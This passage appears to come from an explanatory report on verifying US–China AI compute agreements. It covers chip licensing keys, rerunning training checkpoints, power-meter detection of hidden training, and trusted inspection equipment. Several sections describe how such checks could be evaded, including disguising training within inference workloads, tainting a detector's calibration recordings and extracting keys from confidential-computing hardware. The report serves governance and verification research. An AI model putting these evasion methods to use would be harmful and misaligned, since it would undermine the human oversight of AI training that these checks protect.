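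As a compromise, owners could bind themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes "binding commitments", in which an owner locks its chips to a rule for a fixed period. The owner cannot remove the lock early, and others can confirm that it is in place. Two governments could each commit for six months and promise to renew a month before the end. If either did not renew, the other would have a month's warning.

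### Who holds the keys

Whoever controls the keys that sign licences can shut down every chip that needs one. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to settle how many signatures a licence needs:

- If both must sign, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing.
- If one signature is enough, neither can shut down the other's chips, but each can license a secret project of its own.

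If two rival governments control a licence, requiring one signature lets either approve it alone, and requiring both lets either block it alone. With more governments, a licence could require three signatures out of five. No government could then block or approve it alone, but any three could combine against the other two. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto over new rules for the same reason.

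The rules must also be signed with keys. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, all the main governments sign each update, which expires after a period such as three months so that nobody can keep using old rules. If no new update arrives, the chips lock. One government could then threaten to shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules. This does not help if the only signatories are the United States and China, because a majority would require both and either could still block the extension.

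Letting a single government extend the rules would remove the threat, but a government could then agree to a stricter update and secretly extend the old, looser rules on some of its own chips. Requiring chips to report which version they are running would help, except with chips the government claimed to have lost.

A better answer to a refusal might be a fallback that lets a chip keep running approved models and small jobs after its rules or licence expire. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. A dispute between governments would stop frontier training but leave existing services running, which is close to what supporters of a halt want. But the fallback has to be right from the start, because nobody could force owners to install a corrected version later. Aarne and Petrie consider such a fallback very difficult for early FlexHEG designs.

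The chip's manufacturer has its own key, which signs the firmware. Petrie warns that anyone who stole it could sign firmware that ignored the limits, and that a single flawed release could remain usable on chips that never received a later update. Nvidia made this kind of mistake in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model. The US government could also order Nvidia to sign a special version of the firmware, so China would have good reason to demand a say over this key as well.

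Someone could also accidentally destroy every copy of the licensing keys, which would permanently stop all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences would last for days, so a network failure would not immediately shut down a data centre.

### What exists so far

Nobody has publicly shown a complete version of any of these designs. Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip controls, and lists metering and off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and development. The parts are at different stages:

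- **In commercial use:** H100s accept only firmware with a valid signature and can reject old versions. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.
- **Prototypes:** Researchers have used existing secure hardware to test a model without showing the model to the evaluator or the test to the developer. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures power use from outside the chip.
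- **Simulation:** Ma and colleagues' method of slowing a chip.
- **On paper:** offline licences for AI chips, security blocks, operation counts that travel with the data, licensed limits on cluster size, and joint government approval of training runs.

The items in commercial use show that manufacturers can lock functions behind signatures, but not that the locks would hold against a government that had the chips in its own laboratory.

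### Objections to controls in the chips

The most serious objection is that a government able to switch off chips would have power over every company, university and newspaper that depends on them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also warns that governments could use the mechanisms to expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Supporters reply that the controls would apply only to specialised AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and that FlexHEG can check that rules are being followed without sending details of the work to anyone. Requiring several governments to agree would also make it harder for one of them to abuse the system.

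These safeguards are weaker than they look, because governments could later agree to change the rules. Aarne and Petrie would like to ban certain kinds of future rule in advance but doubt that early versions could do this. Chips that only verify protect better, because they have no function for switching anything off. Ordinary law could still put pressure on their owners to reveal what they were doing, but the chip itself would not.

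The same objection applies between countries. One reader responded to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse by asking, "If you were Xi, would you accept this solution?" Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose an open design that every government can examine, and shared control over updates. An open design would ease fears of a hidden back door, but China's leaders would still have to accept that foreign governments could openly withhold a signature. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling for this reason.

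Security specialists worry about single points of failure, such as a stolen key or a flaw shared by every guarantee processor. Splitting the keys deals with theft. To guard against a shared flaw, Petrie would put several types of security block on each chip, including some that do not use cryptography, so that one discovery could not unlock them all. FlexHEG has less protection against such a flaw, although rival governments could each supply a guarantee processor and require the results to match. That would raise the cost, and a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

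Lost performance may matter more to the companies that buy the chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. They suggest that buyers might accept 1–2% in extra cost normally and 5% if regulations required it. That leaves room for encrypting the links but not the memory. False alarms could be worse, because a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 stoppages a day even if each chip wrongly locked itself only once in ten years.

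Finally, new circuits would not affect chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments need to control only new chips, because older ones will provide a shrinking share of computing power. If sales kept growing at the recent rate, chips sold before the rule took effect would provide only about 6% of total computing power after three years. But if an agreement capped chip production, as MIRI's draft would allow, older chips would stay important for much longer. Even 0.1% of the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would be 20,000 chips, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

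Some older chips could be upgraded. Petrie thinks that H100s probably have the security features needed for offline licensing, and that manufacturers could make the new firmware a condition of the warranty. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that acts as a guarantee processor. Inspectors could have these cards fitted at declared data centres, but they would have to find any chips that owners had hidden before those could be upgraded.

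## Checking what a declared data centre is computing

Most AI chips now in use have no built-in limits, so governments that wanted an agreement soon would need other ways to check what a declared data centre is computing. The owner will not let inspectors read its files, because a rival could copy the model's weights and the training data. Researchers propose that the owner keep a record of its computations that nobody can alter later. Inspectors would then test random pieces of the record in a place from which no secrets can leave.

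### Rerunning pieces of a training run

Many current proposals start from a scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model. The scheme relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An owner can therefore hand over a hash while keeping the file secret, but cannot later pass off a different file as the original.

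The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, the firmware on each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It also calculates a hash of the copy and keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, which contains the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the whole model, called checkpoints. Inspectors receive only hashes of these files.
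3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner must produce the transcript of the run it came from. The owner loads the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes in the inspectors' hands.
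5. The cluster picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
6. If the two are close enough, programs in the cluster check the transcript against the agreement, for example by adding up the operations or testing the finished model. Inspectors learn only whether the run passed.

The scheme works because a model's weights at any point in training depend on everything that went into it so far. To hide a banned model, its owner would have to invent an innocent training history that led to the same weights, which Shavit thinks would be very hard.

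Rerunning only some pieces of a training run reduces the computation inspectors need. Repeating 1% of the run that produced Llama 3.1 405B would take 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 11 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak. Repeating 1% of a 6 × 10^26 FLOP run, which is closer to the present frontier, would take the same cluster nearly six months, so inspectors would have to build a larger cluster or check a smaller share.

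Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to visit. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month would require about 770 visits a year if the limit were 10^25 FLOP, and 60 if it were 1.3 × 10^26. By the same formula, the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty would require about 7,600. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a chip may not store a hash just after a run crosses the limit. Shavit estimated that policing runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take around 230 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

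As with chips that count operations, an owner could try to pass off one long run as several short ones. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known formula, which inspectors can check. This works only for new models, because further training of an old model starts from the weights it already has. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no weights to record. Shavit saw no reliable way to tell such work from training and expected that some chips would have to be exempt.

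### Recording traffic from outside the chips

Shavit's scheme depends on firmware inside chips that the owner controls. Later designs move the recording to separate devices. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash each message that entered or left and send the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner stored the messages.

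An owner might declare that a site is used only to answer customers' questions with one approved model. To check this, inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner loads the matching questions and answers into a trusted facility. The approved model answers the same questions there, and its answers should match the recorded ones. As with random inspections of chips, about 3,200 checks would very probably expose an owner who had misreported 0.1% of the messages.

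The gateway would also rewrite the technical labels on each message and even out the messages' timing, because an owner could hide data in either. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A gateway at the edge of the building makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out, provided that guards also watch for hidden cables and for people carrying storage drives. It does not stop the training itself. These measures would be enough if the worry is that the owner will sell the model or use it elsewhere, but not if the model can do damage inside the building, for instance by helping to design its successor. Recording devices on the cables between the chips would help detect secret training, because training requires heavy traffic between chips.

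Inspectors could also cap connection speeds without building the limit into the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would need access to the building to install the limits, but not to any code. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that a rack of servers needs about 20 kilobytes a second of incoming text to serve customers, and suggests a cap of 100 kilobytes a second. At that speed, sending the corrections from one training step of a 405-billion-weight model would take about 94 days.

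### A data centre that both sides trust

All of these checks require a place to examine the owner's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that the governments jointly build, maintain and guard a neutral data centre for the checks, with only the results leaving the building. The owner would bring the model, code and data, and the facility would confirm that they matched the hashes recorded earlier. The other government would bring its own tests, which it could also keep secret so that the owner could not prepare for them.

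The hashes could come from gateways like the one above or from "confidential computing", a feature of some recent AI chips that encrypts data during processing and signs a statement about which program ran. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the record.

Governments would be nervous about sending anything to such a place. Scher and Thiergart warn that by the time a treaty is needed, details of AI work may be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. A single leak could give a rival the model that the agreement was meant to limit.

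Experts disagree about how soon governments could check what a declared data centre is computing. In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that the split of computing between training and use was something governments could verify then or in the near future. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computations could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They assume a rival determined to cheat, so their estimate is the better guide for a treaty between the United States and China. The UN board's view is more plausible for companies that want to prove their good behaviour.

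### Why reruns do not match exactly

Even an honest owner's rerun will differ slightly from the original. AI chips round the result of each calculation, and they do many additions at once in an order that can vary. For example, if a chip that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but training repeats such steps so many times that the results of two otherwise identical runs gradually diverge.

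Inspectors therefore have to accept an approximate match. The tolerance must be loose enough to avoid accusing honest owners but tight enough to catch cheating. More frequent checkpoints leave less time for drift, but each one can take up terabytes of storage. The same problem arises when inspectors check a model's answers instead of its training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the mismatch that current prototypes must tolerate at about 1% of output.

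The tolerance also helps forgers. Step 5 of Shavit's scheme comes from "proof of learning", a method for showing that someone trained a model. Other researchers have since constructed false transcripts that passed the original version of the test. Shavit concedes that no version has been proven secure, but notes that inspectors have one advantage, because the owner must hand over the hashes without knowing which tests will follow.

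A cryptographic proof of training would avoid both the tolerance and the trusted cluster. The owner's computers would produce a mathematical proof that a particular training procedure led to a particular model, and anyone could check it without seeing the data. However, the computers would have to prove every step of the calculation as well as perform it, and Shavit found the loss of efficiency far too large for frontier models. Ansari still ranked proof of training among the least mature mechanisms in April 2026.

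Even if proofs took less computation to produce, they would show only that the declared work took place. The chips may have done other work as well, which even a perfect rerun of the declared work would not reveal.

### Recognising training by its electricity use

Undeclared training is hard to hide completely because it uses electricity in a distinctive way. After a chip calculates the corrections to a model's weights, it applies them. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor is less busy and power use briefly dips. In a large cluster, thousands of chips also calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly.

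Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They used measurements such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were. But the users were cooperative and had no reason to disguise their work, and Ansari knew of no systematic test against people with a reason to do so.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used a classifier to detect training from readings taken once a second from the counters built into nine types of Nvidia GPU, during 1,404 jobs. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier to catch the disguised jobs. The method fails if the owner can fake the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looked for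 signs of activity that depend less on trusted counters, such as changes in how long the chip takes to complete set tasks, but those tasks still run on the owner's hardware.

An external sensor avoids this weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of an H200 and trained a classifier on five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but trained the detector only on the declared work, so that it would flag anything else. This approach needs no examples of cheating, which is useful when nobody knows how a rival will cheat.

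Fitting a sensor to every chip would be a huge job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) therefore looked for the once-a-second rhythm in readings from a single meter for the whole site. They used simulated data because they had no measurements from a real data centre.

| Test | Where the readings came from | Main result | Result on the hardest disguise |
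|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters on nine types of GPU | 98.2% of jobs classified correctly | 43% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Sensor on one H200 | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Sensor on one H200 | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | The same, but without the disguise that was hardest in the two tests above |
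| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | As little as 27% of five-minute recordings, but 87% of runs over a day |

Mixing small weight updates into long stretches of ordinary use was the most effective disguise against both Rahman and Tajdari's detection method and Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule caught most of this disguised training by looking for the brief dip in power during each update.

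Disguising training also makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp tried disguises that slowed training by 28% to 69%. Another, which worked best against the site meter, did not slow training, but in small experiments the model needed 93% to 267% more computing to learn as much. These losses might deter a company in a close race, but a government with spare chips could decide to accept them.

False alarms may be the bigger problem in practice. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training, so a site running 10,000 such jobs a day would get about 300 false alarms daily. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a cluster of 16,384 chips would produce about 1,900 an hour. The site meter combines a day's readings, which cuts its false alarms to about one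 in a thousand days. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm as the IAEA treats an anomaly, as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a breach. The natural next step would be to rerun the work the owner declared for the time of the alarm.

Kimpson also found that the detector can fail unnoticed if training is mixed into the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. Inspectors have to make these recordings of permitted work on the owner's chips. When training made up about 5% of them, the detector missed the best-hidden training and still raised no alarm on permitted work. Accidentally leaving something out of the recordings is less dangerous because the error is easy to notice. A detector set up without recordings of an idle chip sounded the alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle. Inspectors would need to supervise the recordings, repeat them on several days and regularly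 test the detector with disguised training of their own.

### How weak checks support each other

Inspectors can also use electricity to estimate how much work the chips did in total. The calculation is a kind of bookkeeping:

**unexplained computing = computing the site could have done − declared work that inspectors confirmed − capacity that stood idle**

If the unexplained part is too small for a forbidden training run, the site passes, even if inspectors never learn what it was.

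In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how well power readings can support this calculation on Nvidia A100s. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the voltage and the numbers being multiplied, so an owner could do the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work. With power readings alone, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the site's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format. When they allowed inspectors to rerun the declared work and measure its energy use, and added restrictions on how the chips operated, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% of declared capacity.

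How useful that result is depends on the limit in the agreement. If the same margin held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the owner could secretly perform about 5.9 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a secret training run would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in two days, but a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would take more than three years. The method could therefore help to enforce a limit on frontier-scale training long before it could enforce a halt with a low limit at a site that still served customers.

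Power readings and reruns work well together because each covers the other's blind spot. The rerun confirms that the declared work was real, and the meter limits how much else there could have been. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extend this idea to six layers of checks:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Record what each chip does | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and some chips may need replacing |
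| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Confirm the declared jobs and check that they account for all the computing | Needs separate trusted clusters and methods that do not exist yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report breaches | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
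| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the owner's help | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Suppose each layer has a 40% chance of missing a particular breach. If the layers failed independently, three layers would all miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and all six would miss it 0.4% of the time. A cheat would have to fake the network records, disguise the power use and keep hundreds of employees quiet at the same time.

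That calculation is too optimistic if the same trick defeats several layers. A government that secretly controlled the data centre's guards could tamper with both the taps and the meters. More layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer wrongly accuses an honest owner 1% of the time, at least one of six will do so nearly 6% of the time. Inspectors would need a rule for what to do when only one layer raises an alarm.

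Baker and colleagues think a full version of each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, at least for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They expect owners could get around the three technical layers for now. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so an agreement made soon would depend heavily on them.

### When using a model is part of training it

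Many of these methods assume that training a model looks different from using one. Reinforcement learning weakens that assumption, because the model has to attempt a large number of tasks before training can reward the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which uses the chips in the same way as answering customers. A site that appears only to be running a model could therefore be producing data for training elsewhere.

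Training in which a model learns from its own attempts undermines several of the checks. Its power readings may look like those of ordinary use. Slow connections hinder it less, because the attempts are mostly text. Owners also cannot hand over a hash of their training data before a run begins, as Shavit suggests, because the model creates the data as it learns.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes for checking ordinary use would hardly slow training at all. It names three improvements, any one of which would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms:

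- confirming that more than 95% of a site's computing or memory went to the declared work
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and reloading the approved model
- reducing the unexplained part of the output from about 1% to less than 0.01%

Kimpson and colleagues' best result, with 5.9% unexplained, comes close to the first of these, but only under tight restrictions. The third requires a hundredfold improvement. The essay estimates that such measures could gain at least a year, but gives no assurance that they would still work if AI systems were rapidly inventing new training methods. An update to the essay, however, calls the first and third probably workable.

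Negotiators could make the inspectors' job easier by classifying the attempts that a model generates for reinforcement learning as part of the training run. Inspectors would then have to establish where the output went, which requires network records rather than power meters.

Rules on automated AI research are even harder to check with meters, because a model helping to design its successor would look like any other model in use. To enforce something like Amodei's proposed waiting period, inspectors would have to examine what people asked the model to do. Once negotiators had agreed what counts as AI research, a neutral data centre could run a program that counts how many requests in a sample of the records involve it and reports only the total.

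Engineers have begun to test parts of this on real equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that uses network taps on a rack of H200s and reruns the model's work to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat that equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo gives no error rates for either project, and both are far smaller than a frontier training cluster.

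## Making verification equipment that rivals can trust

The gateways, network taps and power sensors that would check a data centre have to sit inside a building that belongs to the government being inspected. The inspecting government fears that the host will alter these devices to give false readings, while the host fears that the devices will copy its secrets or switch its computers off. Relieving one fear tends to make the other worse. A host that may open a device to look for a hidden transmitter can also tamper with it, but if the inspectors seal the device, the host has to take their word for what it does.

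Most plans for an agreement face the problem of making verification equipment that rivals can trust. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans and found that seven call for on-site inspectors, five for tamper-proof cameras, and four for kill switches.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to settle such fears. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to satisfy US export rules. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the risk of back doors, meaning hidden ways to reach or control the chip. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

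According to TRT World, the regulator said it was suspicious because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and because American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. The regulator was thus using proposals meant to make chips governable as a reason to distrust chips that, according to Nvidia, contained no such controls. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, so the immediate legal consequences were small. But Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20.

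Nvidia also rejected such controls for the future. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia says it supports monitoring software that customers know about and control.

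This argument is strong against a secret control or one with a single key. It is weaker against a published design that needs signatures from several governments, although it could still contain an exploitable flaw. Optional software, which Nvidia prefers, can't be relied on to check a rival, because a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off.

Events since then have probably deepened China's suspicion. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across sites and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Congressman Bill Foster's account of private talks with Nvidia about tracking went further than the company's public statements. In July 2026 Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two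 other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and China responded angrily (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Nvidia may be telling the truth about the H20, but it has no practical way to prove that to China.

### Examining the equipment

China could not settle the question by taking H20s apart. Harack and colleagues explain that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to map them without destroying the chip. Nobody can prove that two such chips are identical either, so finding nothing wrong with one chip does not show that another is safe.

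Destroying a random sample of devices helps only if a cheat has to alter many of them. Examiners who took apart 300 of a site's 10,000 recording devices would very probably catch a cheat who had altered 1% of them, provided they could recognise the alteration. If only one device had been altered, their chance would fall to 3%. A host hiding a large training run would probably have to alter recorders all over the site, whereas a spy might need to alter only one. Sampling therefore protects the inspecting government better than it protects the host.

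Both governments could instead watch every stage of a chip's design and manufacture. But this would expose trade secrets that give TSMC and Nvidia part of their lead, and the companies' home governments would see the exposure as a threat to military security as well as to business. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance unless someone finds a way to supervise production without revealing those secrets.

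Harack and colleagues propose using advanced chips only for the AI work and building the checking equipment from much simpler ones, because examiners can reliably image a chip with larger features and a single layer. Similarly, the guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design checks the AI chip's work without having to trust that chip. A simple chip may be too slow to keep up with the traffic between thousands of AI chips, so Harack and colleagues suggest recording only what enters and leaves a group of chips.

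With simple devices, the two governments could use a fair selection procedure:

1. They agree on a published design, and the inspecting government builds ten copies.
2. The host picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart.
3. Officials from both governments watch the installation and seal the device, so that the host cannot swap it afterwards.

If the inspecting government had bugged one of the ten, the host would have a 90% chance of finding the bug. If it had bugged two or more, a competent examination of the nine would expose at least one. A government that wanted to keep the agreement would be unlikely to risk being caught for a one-in-ten chance of planting a bug.

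Publishing the design lets many more people look for mistakes. American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, and Harack and colleagues suggest going further by offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, open-source designs for the part of a chip that protects its secret keys. But a factory may not follow a sound design, so governments would still have to examine the finished devices.

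Rivals could also avoid relying on any one supplier. The host, the inspecting government and a third country could each build a recorder for the same cable. All three recorders would hash the traffic, but only the host's would keep a readable copy. If the hashes differed, everyone would receive an alert. The third recorder would help identify the faulty device, since a mismatch between only two would not show which was at fault.

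### Limiting what the equipment reveals

Verification equipment can reveal sensitive information even when it works as designed. Harack and colleagues warn that someone with power readings taken 1,000 times a second can extract data from a chip running an AI model, even when the chip encrypts its work. Averages over longer periods do not carry the same risk. Microphones could detect someone drilling into a cabinet, but a recording with exact times could help an enemy locate a military site.

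The usual remedy is to process the readings inside a sealed device that outputs only a "yes" or "no". American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such a device for nuclear weapons material between 1996 and 2002. It would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only whether the material met agreed criteria, such as exceeding a minimum mass. For AI, a similar device might show whether a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without revealing the model's design or even the exact amount of computation used.

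A "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand answers carry at most 125 bytes. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so nobody could steal them this way. But twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one item from about a million, such as one location on a list. The governments would have to agree in advance which questions inspectors could ask and how often. The host would also want to read the program that answers the questions.

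Harack and colleagues also suggest a way to stop the host from using a model before the checks are complete. The finished model would leave the data centre encrypted with two keys, one from each government. Neither government could decrypt it alone, and the inspecting government would hand over its key once the model had passed. This would give the host a strong reason to cooperate, but the host would also have to trust its rival not to invent problems and hold back a model that might have cost billions of dollars.

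Military sites need the most protection, so MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would allow more automated checks at sensitive facilities and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The equipment would then matter most where inspectors had the fewest chances to examine it. Keeping large AI clusters away from sensitive military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend, would be easier, but governments that already run AI at such sites would have to move it.

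### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

No one could alter a tamper-proof device and still use it, but Harack and colleagues treat such a device as a theoretical ideal. Real devices can be tamper-resistant, meaning that altering them takes more time, skill and money. They can also be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves signs an inspector can find, such as a broken seal.

Ansari argues that the right protection depends on who is trying to cheat:

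| Who might cheat | What they could realistically do | What the protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reports | Exploit weak software and disguise its work | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A well-funded group in a country with lax rules | Attack selected chips physically | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A government | Take chips apart in specialised laboratories, or corrupt the supply chain | Leave evidence that others can find |

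No known protection will keep a government's best laboratory out of a chip forever, but Ansari argues that tamper-evident protection does not have to. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, and even a government could not plausibly alter them one at a time. Each altered chip would also give inspectors another chance to find a broken seal, a mismatch with the registry or physical changes inside the chip. IAEA inspectors similarly cannot stop a government from diverting its own uranium, but they can make it likely that others will find out.

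Tamper-evident protection also suits the host, because a seal or a camera pointed at a cabinet need not reveal anything about the computation inside. It may be available sooner, too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, using seals, special packaging and video surveillance.

Ansari is persuasive about attacks on individual chips, but some attacks do not have to be repeated for each chip. If many devices share a secret key, someone who extracts it from one could imitate the rest. A back door added at the factory would be in every chip in the production run, and the seals would be intact because the chips were compromised before inspectors sealed them. Ansari considers such supply-chain attacks the more serious threat from governments. Giving each device its own key would help against key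 theft, and using independent suppliers and examining randomly chosen chips would help against back doors.

Evidence of tampering can also come too late. This is a bigger problem for a chip that is supposed to block forbidden training runs than for one that only reports them. If a government defeats the block and finishes a run before the next inspection, inspectors will find proof of cheating when the government already has the model. The FlexHEG proposal therefore calls for the enclosure to erase its keys, or permanently disable the chip, if it detects an intrusion. That would be a stronger deterrent, but an accident or a faulty sensor could destroy an honest owner's equipment.

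### When the host owns the machine

Confidential computing seems to avoid some of these problems, because the chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it ran. Cloud customers already use it to keep data private from the company that runs the servers. An inspector could ask for the same signed statements from a rival's data centre.

In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets from machines with this protection. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both require physical access, and a full fix requires changes to the processor. Software updates alone therefore cannot fully protect machines already sold.

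The manufacturers had not promised protection against these attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used version of the technology, explains that the technology's designers always assumed that whoever housed the machine would not attack the hardware. Nvidia's protection for the H100 rests on the same assumption. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company guards its buildings and would lose its customers if it attacked them.

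Under a treaty, the party that houses the machine is the one under suspicion. *TEE Anchor* recommends checking which organisation manages a machine as a stopgap until better hardware is available. In a treaty inspection, that check would only confirm that the suspect has unlimited access to the machine. A host with a stolen key might be able to sign a false statement that looks genuine. Signed statements from the host's own building can support other evidence, but they should not decide whether the host has complied.

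The same chips would be much more useful in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, where both governments would control who could touch the machines. In the host's own buildings, inspectors could seal the racks and point cameras at them, so an attacker would have to defeat the seals and cameras as well as the chip. Inspectors could also send each chip a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. If a chip stopped responding, they would notice before anyone had much time to tamper with it, although this check also fails if the host has already copied the key.

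### Three lessons from nuclear arms control

Until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the superpowers verified nuclear arms agreements from a distance, mainly with satellites. That treaty and its successors let inspectors onto the other side's bases, so negotiators had to settle many of the same questions about equipment and secrets.

The START treaties of 1991 and 2010 let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its front section with the warheads under covers. The host could also examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival to make sure it could do nothing unrelated to the inspection. An AI agreement could copy both rules. Inspectors could use readers that the host had already examined to count chips and check their identities without seeing any code. The START inspections still depended on political goodwill. Those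 under the 2010 treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

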